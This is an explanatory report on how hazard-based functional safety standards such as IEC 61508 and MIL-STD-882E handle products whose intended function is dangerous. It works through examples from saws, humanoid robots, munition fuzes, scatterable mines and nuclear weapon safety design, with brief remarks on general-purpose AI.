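# Why hazard-based safety engineering struggles when the dangerous behavior is the product's function

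## What functional safety assumes about hazards

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same danger but is not functional safety, because it does not have to detect anything or act. The example comes from IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's short guide to its standard IEC 61508, which covers protective systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts.

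IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. The current edition dates from 2010, and the next should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Makers of sensors and controllers apply IEC 61508 directly, while railways, carmakers and the process industry mostly use standards specific to their sectors. Machine builders can also choose ISO 13849, which has older origins.

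Under both standards, engineers list the events in which equipment could hurt someone, then add functions that bring the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which that harm cannot occur. Often the safe state is "off". This method suits a boiler or a press, whose owners never want an explosion or a crushed hand. It is harder to apply to weapons, hacking tools and AI models that can answer questions about pathogens, because some of the harm they do comes from their working exactly as built. How much of the method carries over to them depends on its assumptions.

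### From equipment to safety integrity level

Functional safety work begins with the equipment under control, the machine or plant whose risk engineers want to reduce. Engineers must use judgment to draw its boundary. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, advises splitting a ship into several pieces of equipment, but not treating the propeller as a separate piece, because its dangers depend on the engine that turns it. Engineers leave protective systems outside the boundary so that they can first assess how dangerous the equipment would be without them.

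The next step is to identify the hazardous events. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning drum of a washing machine. A hazardous event exposes someone to that hazard, as when the door opens while the drum is turning. To find such events in a process plant, a group of specialists often runs a hazard and operability study. They take the plant section by section, combine a quantity such as pressure or flow with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "reverse", and ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For "more pressure" in a vessel that separates gas from liquid, they may find that an outlet valve closing by mistake could cause an explosion.

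For each event, engineers estimate how often it would happen without protection and compare that with a tolerable frequency. The estimate is based on failure data and experience, but the tolerable frequency is a decision, which Lundteigen admits is awkward because it implies accepting some deaths. Offshore oil and gas companies often use once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) objects that the standard defines tolerable risk by society's current values. By that definition, every country's roads are safe regardless of the death toll, because people keep driving on them.

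If the estimate exceeds the tolerable figure, something has to close the gap. It may be a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would pass its design limit 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and the operator can tolerate 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the expected one gives the largest failure probability that the protection may have:

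0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The protection may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), a probability of 0.0005. The inverse of this probability, 2,000, is the risk reduction factor. IEC 61508 sorts failure probabilities into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), and 0.0005 falls in SIL 3.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) | Risk reduction factor for functions on demand |
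|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it. A higher SIL requires a lower failure rate and also brings stricter rules for hardware, software, tools and working procedures, because nobody can calculate the probability of every design mistake.

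A plant need not get all of its risk reduction from one function. In one example, Lundteigen splits the same factor of 2,000 between a function that fails at most once in 100 demands and a different kind of protection that fails at most once in 20. Multiplying the two is valid only if the layers of protection are independent of each other and of whatever starts the event. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, states this condition for the common method called layers of protection analysis.

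The arithmetic also contains an assumption that is easy to miss. It treats the vessel as safe whenever the protection operates, so that an explosion can happen only through a failure of the protection. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, brings this into the open by breaking the risk reduction into parts:

actual reduction = reduction from a flawless safety function − reduction lost when the function fails to act − new risk when it acts wrongly

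A SIL limits the two losses but does not affect the risk reduction that a flawless function would give, which depends on what the function does and how well it does it. If a flawless function would remove a tenth of the risk, a SIL 4 version would still remove no more than a tenth. Fowler complains that transport engineers concentrate on the failures and neglect the risk reduction a function gives when it works.

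### A saw can fit

A machine whose function is dangerous is not necessarily a problem for the method. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, sets out the order in which a machine builder should try to reduce risk under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The builder should first try to remove the danger by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and then use warnings, training and protective clothing. The first step does little for a power saw, because any blade that can cut wood can also cut a finger.

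Guards and stop functions provide most of the protection instead. The IEC's guide describes a similar machine, with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that workers lift for cleaning. Once the cover rises by 5 millimetres, a switch cuts the power and applies a brake, and the blade must stop within one second. The guide assigns this function SIL 2. On a saw, a guard can cover the part of the blade that is not in the wood, and the motor can stop when the operator lets go of the switch. None of this makes the saw worse at its function, cutting wood, because a guard can keep hands away from the blade while it cuts.

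ISO 13849 sets how reliable the saw's stop function has to be. The builder rates how severe the injury could be, how often people come near the blade and whether they could still pull away. These ratings give a required performance level from a, the least demanding, to e. The builder then chooses one of five standard architectures, which differ in how much they duplicate and check their own parts. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is calculated from the architecture and three other properties: how long each channel runs on average before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures the diagnostics catch, and how well duplicated parts resist a single cause that would disable both. This rate determines the level achieved, which must at least equal the level required. Levels b and c correspond to SIL 1, d to SIL 2 and e to SIL 3, while level a falls below the SIL scale.

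### Separation by state, by place and by user

This report calls a hazard separable if someone can remove it, or keep it away from people, while the product still does its job. The saw's hazard is separable by state, by place or target, and by user. The report adds this distinction, which the standards do not make, to compare products that engineers rarely discuss together.

Separation by state relies on a safe state, a condition of the machine in which the harm cannot happen. A saw with a stopped blade is safe, but it also cannot cut wood. This loss matters little, because nobody needs the saw to cut while a hand is under the guard. If a product is dangerous at the same moment its function is needed, switching it off prevents the harm only by denying the user that function.

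Separation by place or target lets the machine keep running and controls what it can reach. Fowler illustrates it with people crossing a busy road. He treats the flow of traffic as the equipment under control. The main hazard is that vehicles and pedestrians need the same patch of road at the same time, which happens even when nothing has broken down. He concludes that pedestrians and moving traffic must be kept apart in time or space, which a signal-controlled crossing, a footbridge or an underpass would each do. For a tool that acts on a chosen object, the corresponding question is whether it can act only on permitted objects.

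Separation by user depends on who holds the controls. Machine builders handle it by assuming a level of training, providing instructions, and sometimes requiring a key. It matters far more for dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A security tester and a thief may run the same program in the same way against the same kind of computer, and the difference is that the tester has permission.

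General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, including ones its maker did not specify, and this causes trouble at an earlier step. A risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts by defining the machine's limits, meaning how and where people will use it and what training they will have. The EU's Machinery Directive even includes a well-defined task in its definition of a machine. If engineers cannot list a system's tasks, they have no obvious way to tell when their list of hazards is complete.

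A separate problem is whether AI can be part of the protection against a hazard. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. Training data give only an implicit specification, engineers cannot review what the system has learned as they would review ordinary code, and its behavior may be hard to predict. General-purpose models raise a different problem because the AI is also the source of the hazard.

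### When switching off is the danger

Ordinary products, not just weapons and AI, can lack a safe unpowered state. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Siemens. If a walking two-legged robot loses power, it falls over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is standing still, which requires a working controller, working sensors and electricity. The usual machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, and the team calls the resulting hole in certification the fail-passive gap.

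In one study, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes in a partly enclosed space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain covered the open side. If a person broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and keep its balance. Everything up to the sending of that command used certified components and could be assessed with established methods, but the robot's response could not. In the Siemens emergency-stop design used for comparison, two switches cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

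A faster stop does not always help either. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The team put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the cell.

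The team reported results for only one kind of test. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced halt every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because twelve successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of about one in five, and even SIL 1 requires better than one in ten. Ding and colleagues accordingly claim no certification for the complete system.

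Switching the humanoid off doesn't reliably make it safe, because it could fall, but a fence that kept people out of reach of a fall would still protect them while the robot carried on moving cubes. IEC 61508 also covers systems that must keep running to stay safe. The IEC's guide lists fly-by-wire aircraft controls and the systems that hold a ship in position beside an offshore installation among its examples of safety-related systems, and an airliner's controls have to keep working throughout a flight. The humanoid lacks evidence that its controller is reliable enough, which better engineering might supply. More reliable control would not help with a product whose purpose is to cause harm, because it would only make the harm more certain.

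### How much of the premise survives

Safety standards recognize that harm can occur without a malfunction, though critics sometimes claim otherwise. In his reading of IEC 61508, Fowler calls the equipment under control inherently hazardous, and traffic endangers pedestrians even when every car works perfectly. ISO 21448, the automotive standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals specifically with harm in the absence of a fault. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an article on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", summarizes the standard as covering unreasonable risk from insufficient functions, limited performance or foreseeable misuse. For example, a car's perception system may miss a pedestrian even though no part is broken.

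ISO 21448 still assumes that the hazard can be separated from the product's intended function. The carmaker intends the car to drive without hitting anyone, so engineers can bring the real car closer to that intent without having to remove a harm that the customer asked for.

The standards consider some incorrect use as well as correct use. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety into standards, covers both intended use, as specified by the maker, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behavior. A typical example is a carpenter who ties back a guard to work faster, and the maker can respond with a guard that is harder to defeat or less of a nuisance. Deliberate violence is also predictable in the everyday sense, but even if a knife maker accepted it as foreseeable misuse, none of the usual measures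 would produce a kitchen knife that cuts meat and cannot wound a person.

The text of IEC 61508 supports the idea that every protection must restore a safe state more than practice does. Ladkin points out that an airbag fails the standard's definition of a safety function because the car is just as wrecked after it inflates. He suggests treating it as an "honorary safety function" because it makes injuries less severe. Jahanian makes a similar point about fires in road tunnels, where fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation all begin after the hazardous event. Protection can therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't restore a safe state, provided that everyone involved wants less harm.

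Sources differ on whether functional safety covers malicious acts. The IEC's 2004 guide, written for the first edition, excludes precautions against unauthorized people who might damage the protective systems. Fowler, working from the 2010 edition, includes malevolent and unauthorized action in the hazard analysis. For IEC 62061, the machinery standard that uses SILs, IEC refers readers to a separate document for specific security measures. Zhao borrows a distinction in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Using a working tool to attack someone doesn't fit neatly into either category. The system harms its surroundings, as in safety, but the harm starts with a hostile person, as in security, and the system itself may not be damaged.

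A safety function can reduce risk only as far as its flawless operation would prevent or lessen the harm, and it leaves the product useful only if the harm can be separated from the use. IEC 61508 does not state this as an axiom, but it follows from Fowler's breakdown, because where harm and use coincide, even a flawless function can reduce the risk by almost nothing unless the owner gives up the use. Defenders of the standards can correctly reply that functional safety was never meant to do everything. The IEC's guide calls it "just one method of dealing with hazards" and gives primary importance to others, such as inherently safe design. The problem is therefore a gap in what functional safety covers, rather than an error in how the standards treat products such as boilers.

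Using these frequencies also assumes that nobody causes the failures on purpose. An outlet valve is no more likely to stick when the relief system is down for repair, but a person who wants the explosion might wait for that moment, try again after a failed attempt, or disable two layers of protection together. The one in 100 and the one in 20 then no longer multiply to one in 2,000, and past failure rates are a poor guide to how often the demand will come.

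Whether the remaining harm is a safety problem depends partly on definitions. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which is broad enough to include a warhead. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, while the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that safety also includes harm that follows from a system's intent. Even the narrow definition leaves safety engineers with plenty of work. A shell that explodes in its crate harms people nobody meant to harm, and its designers can prevent that without impairing the shell's intended function.

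## How fuzes keep munitions safe until they are armed

A fuze controls when a shell's main charge goes off. It has to set off the charge at the target and no earlier, despite years of storage, rough transport and the shock of firing. Nobody wants the shell to explode until it is well clear of the people who fired it, so up to that point a fuze designer's problem resembles a boiler maker's. Military engineers handle it much as engineers following IEC 61508 would, and their limit for accidents in storage is stricter than any on the SIL scale.

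### Two locks and a safe distance

In many munitions a small, sensitive detonator sets off a larger charge, which sets off the next, until the main charge explodes. A barrier in this chain can stop an accidental detonation from spreading, and arming the fuze moves the barrier out of the way. In fuzes without a barrier, switches hold back the electrical energy that would fire the detonator.

The NATO standard STANAG 4187 contains the main safety rules for fuzes. NATO issued the current version in June 2022, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a presentation from the US Army's fuze office. *Safety Assessment of Fuzing Systems Using IEC 61508* (Siebold, Larisch and Häring, 2010) quotes the key clauses from the fourth edition. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents unintentional arming,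 and the design must minimize the chance that one cause defeats both. Other processes in the munition must not interfere with the control of these features. At least one feature must also block arming after launch until the munition has reached a specified safe separation distance or an equivalent delay has passed.

A fuze therefore needs some way to distinguish a launch from a fall off a truck. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the rule planned for the next US fuze standard, under which a fuze could arm only through a sequence of actions that follow from sensing physical conditions during and after launch. Designers were also to prefer energy supplied by the launch over stored energy, since a fuze that contains no energy is hard to set off in storage.

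The mines that US forces scatter from aircraft or artillery follow such a sequence. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reproduces the steps from an Army manual. At launch the mine must receive two arming signals, usually one physical, such as spin or acceleration, and one electronic. A countdown then lets the mine come to rest and the dispenser get away. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its circuits. About one in 200 fail the test and self-destruct immediately, and the others become live.

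The US standard *MIL-STD-1316E*, which a new edition replaced in 2017, sets different failure limits for different phases:

| Phase | Failures to prevent arming | Failures to prevent an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence deliberately begins | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

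These rules fit small armed drones less well. A quadcopter takes off without the violent acceleration of a shell fired from a gun, and it may return with its explosive unused. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new US guideline for remotely controlled fuzes that operators can safely recover, and a related NATO standard due for ratification in September 2026. US weapons boards have 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones.

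### Beyond SIL 4

Siebold and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer EMI, wanted to use IEC 61508 to meet the fuze standards. The central concepts match well, because a fuze's safety features act as safety functions whose safe state is "unarmed". The team also matched clauses of STANAG 4187 to ten of the sixteen phases in the IEC 61508 life cycle, but listed none for the other six, which include operation, modification and disposal.

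To find the required reliability, they took the limit of one failure in a million fuzes and spread it over ten years before launch, rounding a year up to 10,000 hours:

0.000001 ÷ (10 × 10,000 hours) = 10⁻¹¹ per hour

SIL 4, the strictest band, ends at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fuze's rate has to be a hundred times lower, which would be SIL 6 if the bands continued. Expressed as a probability per demand, the same one-in-a-million requirement would be SIL 5. Both are beyond SIL 4, where, by the team's reading, IEC 61508 requires at least two independent safety functions. STANAG 4187 also requires two safety features.

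As with any layers of protection, the second function gives its full benefit only if no common cause, such as a fire in storage, can disable both. Testing alone could hardly confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because 95% confidence would require about three million fuzes to last ten years without a failure. So MIL-STD-1316E requires verification by test and analysis only "to the extent practical".

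The per-hour figure is also misleading for short phases. If the fuze takes one second to reach safe separation, the limit of one arming failure in a thousand equals 3.6 failures per hour, far too lax for even SIL 1. The same limit, expressed as a probability of failure per demand, falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Engineers who apply the scale to a munition therefore have to choose the measure for each phase.

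The team uses the term "comfort functions" for functions that serve convenience or performance rather than safety. The study's most widely applicable conclusion is that designers must treat comfort functions as safety functions if they cannot separate the two. Janow describes a similar US rule, under which any components, including software, that designers cannot isolate from the safety features count as part of the fuzing system and must meet its standard. If a missile's guidance computer also controlled arming, for example, its guidance software might need the same scrutiny as the arming software. This is a good reason to keep arming logic small and separate. In a product whose functions all share the same parts, the rule would apply to almost everything.

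The Fraunhofer study is a set of slides with a generic example, so it shows that the concepts fit together but not how a particular fuze performed. It does note that German developers already use IEC 61508 for weapon systems. Its argument is persuasive for the period before arming, when the safe state is obvious and the user loses nothing by keeping the fuze in it.

### Where the harm at the target goes

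MIL-STD-1316E requires designers to calculate failure rates from manufacture until safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". After that, the user wants the explosion that the safety features were preventing.

The broader US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, excludes the intended explosion through its definitions. According to Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the standard limits mishaps to unintentional harm and defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event, or series of events, resulting in death, injury or damage. Rodriguez explains that the word "unplanned" was added to emphasize that mishaps are typically not planned events. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), already included this idea in its foreword, which describes protecting people from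 accidental death while the department carries out its mission.

The exclusion makes sense once one tries to use the standard's risk matrix. Engineers rate the severity of each possible mishap, with any death counting as catastrophic, and then its probability. The two ratings give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
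| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

In the companion presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill (2012) explains that "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. If a fuze does better than its one-in-a-million limit, an accidental explosion is catastrophic but improbable, which makes it a medium risk. The manager of the weapons program can accept a medium risk, but a high risk needs approval from a senior acquisition executive.

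The intended explosion would also be catastrophic, and across a stockpile in wartime it would be frequent, so the matrix would rate its risk as high. The first option in the standard for any hazard is to eliminate it through design, which, taken literally, would mean leaving out the warhead. A weapons program cannot do that, so the standard must have some way to exclude the intended effect.

This division of labor is sensible. Fuze engineers are not specially qualified to judge whether a bridge is a lawful target, and people who disagree about a war can still agree that shells should not explode in trucks. Commanders choose the targets, and lawyers review new weapons. One document can still cover both kinds of requirement. The weapons safety manual of Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV (2020), has a section on international law beside its section on system safety.

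But the boundary also leaves out deaths that nobody intended. Suppose a shell hits its target exactly and kills a family next door. Their deaths fit the definition of a mishap because they were unintentional, but the explosion doesn't fit the definition of a hazard because it was planned. The wording leaves it unclear whether safety engineers should consider such deaths. The fuze limits don't resolve this, because the calculation can end once friendly forces are out of danger.

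MIL-STD-882E makes one exception for planned events. Its definition of a mishap includes their negative environmental impacts, which Rodriguez says lets environmental specialists use the same risk assessment. Pollution from planned firing on a range therefore counts, but the definition has no similar clause for bystanders killed by a planned strike. Such a clause would not make the matrix a good guide to targeting, because the number of bystanders killed depends heavily on where commanders fire. But designers also influence that number through the weapon's accuracy and the size of the explosion, and the definitions do not clearly require safety engineers to estimate it.

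### Duds

A munition can be dangerous both when it works and when it fails, usually to different people. In a crate, a munition is safe if it has not exploded, but one left unexploded in a field after a battle may be hit by a farmer's plough.

Safety features can add to the number of duds, because each has to release before the munition can explode at the target. If two features each release correctly 99 times in 100, about 2% of munitions will be duds even if every other part works. A third feature could protect the crew better but leave more duds behind.

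Harm from duds falls within MIL-STD-882E more easily than harm at the target, because a dud exploding under a plough is an unplanned event and any death it causes is unintentional. Gill also describes a process that covers the whole life cycle and effects on the public. However, the fuze failure limits in MIL-STD-1316E stop applying well before a munition becomes a dud.

For some mines, *Amended Protocol II* (1996) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that permanently disables it by exhausting an essential part, such as a battery. The two mechanisms resemble the layers of protection around a pressure vessel, except that the first protects people by detonating the mine. Together, they must leave no more than one mine in a thousand still working as a mine after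 120 days. If the full 10% survived the first mechanism, the back-up would have to disable at least 99% of them.

These figures cover all anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, and most hand-placed ones outside fenced, marked and monitored areas. For anti-vehicle mines delivered remotely, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only to the extent feasible and gives no failure rate. A cluster submunition, one of the small explosives that a cluster bomb releases, does not count as a mine if its designers meant it to explode on impact.

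The US Department of Defense reported much better performance than the protocol requires. It put the self-destruct reliability of its scatterable mines at 99.99%, based on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years that left no live mines. US forces reported using about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so at that rate about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. According to GAO's report on land mines, a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 that had failed. Even if there were none anywhere else, the failure rate would be 1.7%, nearly 170 times the official rate.

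The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies. The contractor counted 746 anti-tank mines of a type that US forces reported firing only 432 of, and this discrepancy is unexplained. If the forces used more mines than they recorded, the true failure rate would be lower. But GAO notes that the department supplied no alternative data, and that its own program manager had visited the clearance work and judged the recording accurate. The Army's 1998 field manual said that 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, which is much closer to the contractor's count than to 0.01%. The exact rate remains uncertain, but the evidence gives little reason to trust the proving-ground figure on a battlefield.

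A rate of 1.7% would satisfy the protocol's 10% limit, but that limit did not exist in 1991 and would have covered only about half of the mines found. Nobody can tell whether the mines would have met the limit of one in a thousand, because the count does not show how many still worked as mines. A mine with a dead battery still contains explosive. More than a year after the war, clearance workers reported what they believed were mine duds exploding with no apparent trigger, and speculated that desert heat was the cause.

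The contractor found nearly 118,000 unexploded cluster submunitions in the same sector, about 60 times the number of mines. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, published in 1993, reports a dud rate above the Army's goal and attributes it to problems with both design and deployment. Some rockets cooled to −25°F (about −32°C) had a dud rate of 23% in tests, but the Army had not retested them at temperatures like those of the Gulf War. GAO cautioned that dud rates in combat may differ from those in acceptance tests.

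Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish news report on the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey. The total does not separate casualties of attacks from later casualties of duds, so it cannot show how many a more reliable fuze would have prevented. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that 124 countries are in the treaty that bans these weapons. The five countries that used them in 2025 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, and none had signed it.

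## Nuclear weapons that must detonate on order and never otherwise

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes safety as preventing a nuclear detonation under all circumstances "except when directed by the President".

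Like the word "unplanned" in MIL-STD-882E, this exception excludes the weapon's intended use from the safety engineer's job. The standard method works well for what remains, because a nuclear weapon spends decades in storage or on alert, when everyone wants it to stay inert. For almost its whole life, engineers can therefore separate the hazard from the intended function by the weapon's state. But the "always" requirement, that the weapon detonate whenever ordered, limits how safe they can make it in storage or on alert.

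### Removable cores and sealed weapons

The first bombs were very safe for most of their lives because crews kept the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that undergoes the chain reaction, apart from the explosives until shortly before use. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) calls such weapons inherently safe until assembly. Donnell worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by another Sandia engineer, Weaver, counts five accidents in 1950 alone, most of them bomber crashes. None risked a nuclear explosion, because the fissile core was not in place.

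From the late 1950s, factories sealed the fissile material inside the weapon. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that sealed weapons were easier to maintain and exposed workers to less radiation. They also made long-range missiles practical, since nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight. Sealed weapons were also ready for immediate use. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted some bombers fully armed and on continual alert, called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor".

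Safety now depended on switches instead of distance. Many used a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply the same voltage. Other devices closed a circuit when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a falling bomb.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence in both. The first bomb's parachute opened and the sequence continued almost to the end, but a switch in the "safe" position kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The second bomb's parachute failed, which halted the sequence earlier. The impact with the ground turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb would have needed to fire.

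Eight years later the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The crash had damaged or activated the first bomb's other three safety mechanisms. The switch worked as its designers intended, but that is a weak defense of the design, given what the impact did to the same switch in the second bomb. Jones also found that short circuits and crew mistakes had armed such switches on other flights.

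The Goldsboro accident exposed a problem that a conventional fuze does not solve. A fuze can distinguish a launch from a fall off a truck by sensing the physical conditions of launch, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber meets much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose. Engineers therefore needed the weapon to respond to something that an accident could not produce.

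### The unique signal and the weak part

Nuclear weapon designers guard against accidental detonation with the unique signal, a long pattern of electrical pulses that a person must deliberately send. They choose a pattern that lightning, static electricity or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and they do not store it in the weapon. A switch called a stronglink blocks the path to the firing circuits until it receives this pattern, and locks in the safe position if it receives a wrong one. A second stronglink responds to a different pattern, which the weapon generates only after sensing the expected flight path. An accident like the one at Goldsboro might cause the weapon to generate the second pattern, but the first stronglink would still lack the signal that a person must send.

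Under the principle Sandia's engineers call incompatibility, the weapon responds only to energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. This principle works with isolation, which keeps all other energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Those parts sit inside a metal barrier that blocks stray current, and the stronglinks are the only gates through it.

However, no barrier survives every fire. In the late 1960s, Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon components and found that melted circuit boards formed new connections and that impacts could force switches closed. They concluded that the weapon should stop working before its barrier failed, a principle called inoperability. Designers now include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that heat destroys at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the stronglink to a steel padlock and the weaklink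 to an ice cream bar, which melts in a fire long before the lock softens.

The great advantage of this arrangement is that engineers need not foresee each accident. They only need to know that the weak part will fail before the strong one, which depends on material properties such as melting points. Sandia prefers such passive features to devices that must detect danger and respond. Much of this is not functional safety by the IEC's definition, because a weaklink protects through what it is made of, like the heat-resistant insulation on a motor. A weapon can rely on passive protection because it does not have to function until it is used. Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, another Sandia paper, contrasts a weapon with an airliner, which must keep functioning to stay safe.

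### Where one in a billion came from

The numerical limits date from 1968, when Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them out in a letter. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes the reasoning. A typical earlier requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Walske worried about the first reading. With about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be:

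0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

No politician could defend that. Sandia's designers had actually meant one in a million per accident, so Walske kept that figure for accidents and chose a limit a thousand times stricter for ordinary life. Across 10,000 weapons, one in a billion gives a national risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level". The Walske criteria, with later additions, set these limits:

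| Situation | Greatest allowed chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before the arming signals | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| An accident, before the arming signals | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |
| The explosive goes off at a single point, as in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After launch or release, before final arming | 1 in 10,000 for a warhead, 1 in 1,000 for a bomb |

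As with fuzes, the limits are far stricter before the weapon is on its way than after. Spread over a 30-year life, the limit of one in a billion comes to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, some 260,000 times lower than the lower bound of SIL 4.

Walske's figures were a decision about tolerable risk, like the frequencies oil companies choose for their platforms. They also depended on what engineers thought they could achieve. Brewer reports that people present at the time gave three reasons for the numbers: they intended never to have an accidental detonation, they wanted to make its probability vanishingly small, and they believed that combinations of independent parts could reach such levels.

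### Arguing for what no test can show

Sandia does not claim to have proved that its weapons meet these limits. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, uses the word "asserted" instead. To see why, take a single safety subsystem that may fail once in a thousand exposures. If that were its true failure rate, it would still have an even chance of passing 693 tests in a row:

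0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5

About 700 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence that the subsystem meets its limit, and that confidence applies only to the conditions tested. Many of these tests would destroy the hardware, and no series of tests could cover every combination of fire, crushing and stray current.

The historical record cannot show that an accident is very unlikely to cause a nuclear detonation. The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents without one. Even if all 32 had been equally dangerous, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detonation chance as high as about 9% per accident. Some of the accidents involved weapons without their cores, so the record is even weaker evidence about sealed designs.

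Engineers instead divide the requirement among subsystems, each of which they assert will fail no more than once in a thousand exposures. Two of them protect the weapon in an accident, and a third adds protection in normal conditions:

Accident: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Normal conditions: 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

This multiplication, like the one in layers of protection analysis, is valid only if the failures are independent. Brewer defines two failures as independent if learning that one has happened does not change your estimate of how likely the other is. Using different parts does not guarantee independence, because one cause can still disable both. A flood might corrode one component and short-circuit another, and a badly written maintenance procedure can disable two components months apart.

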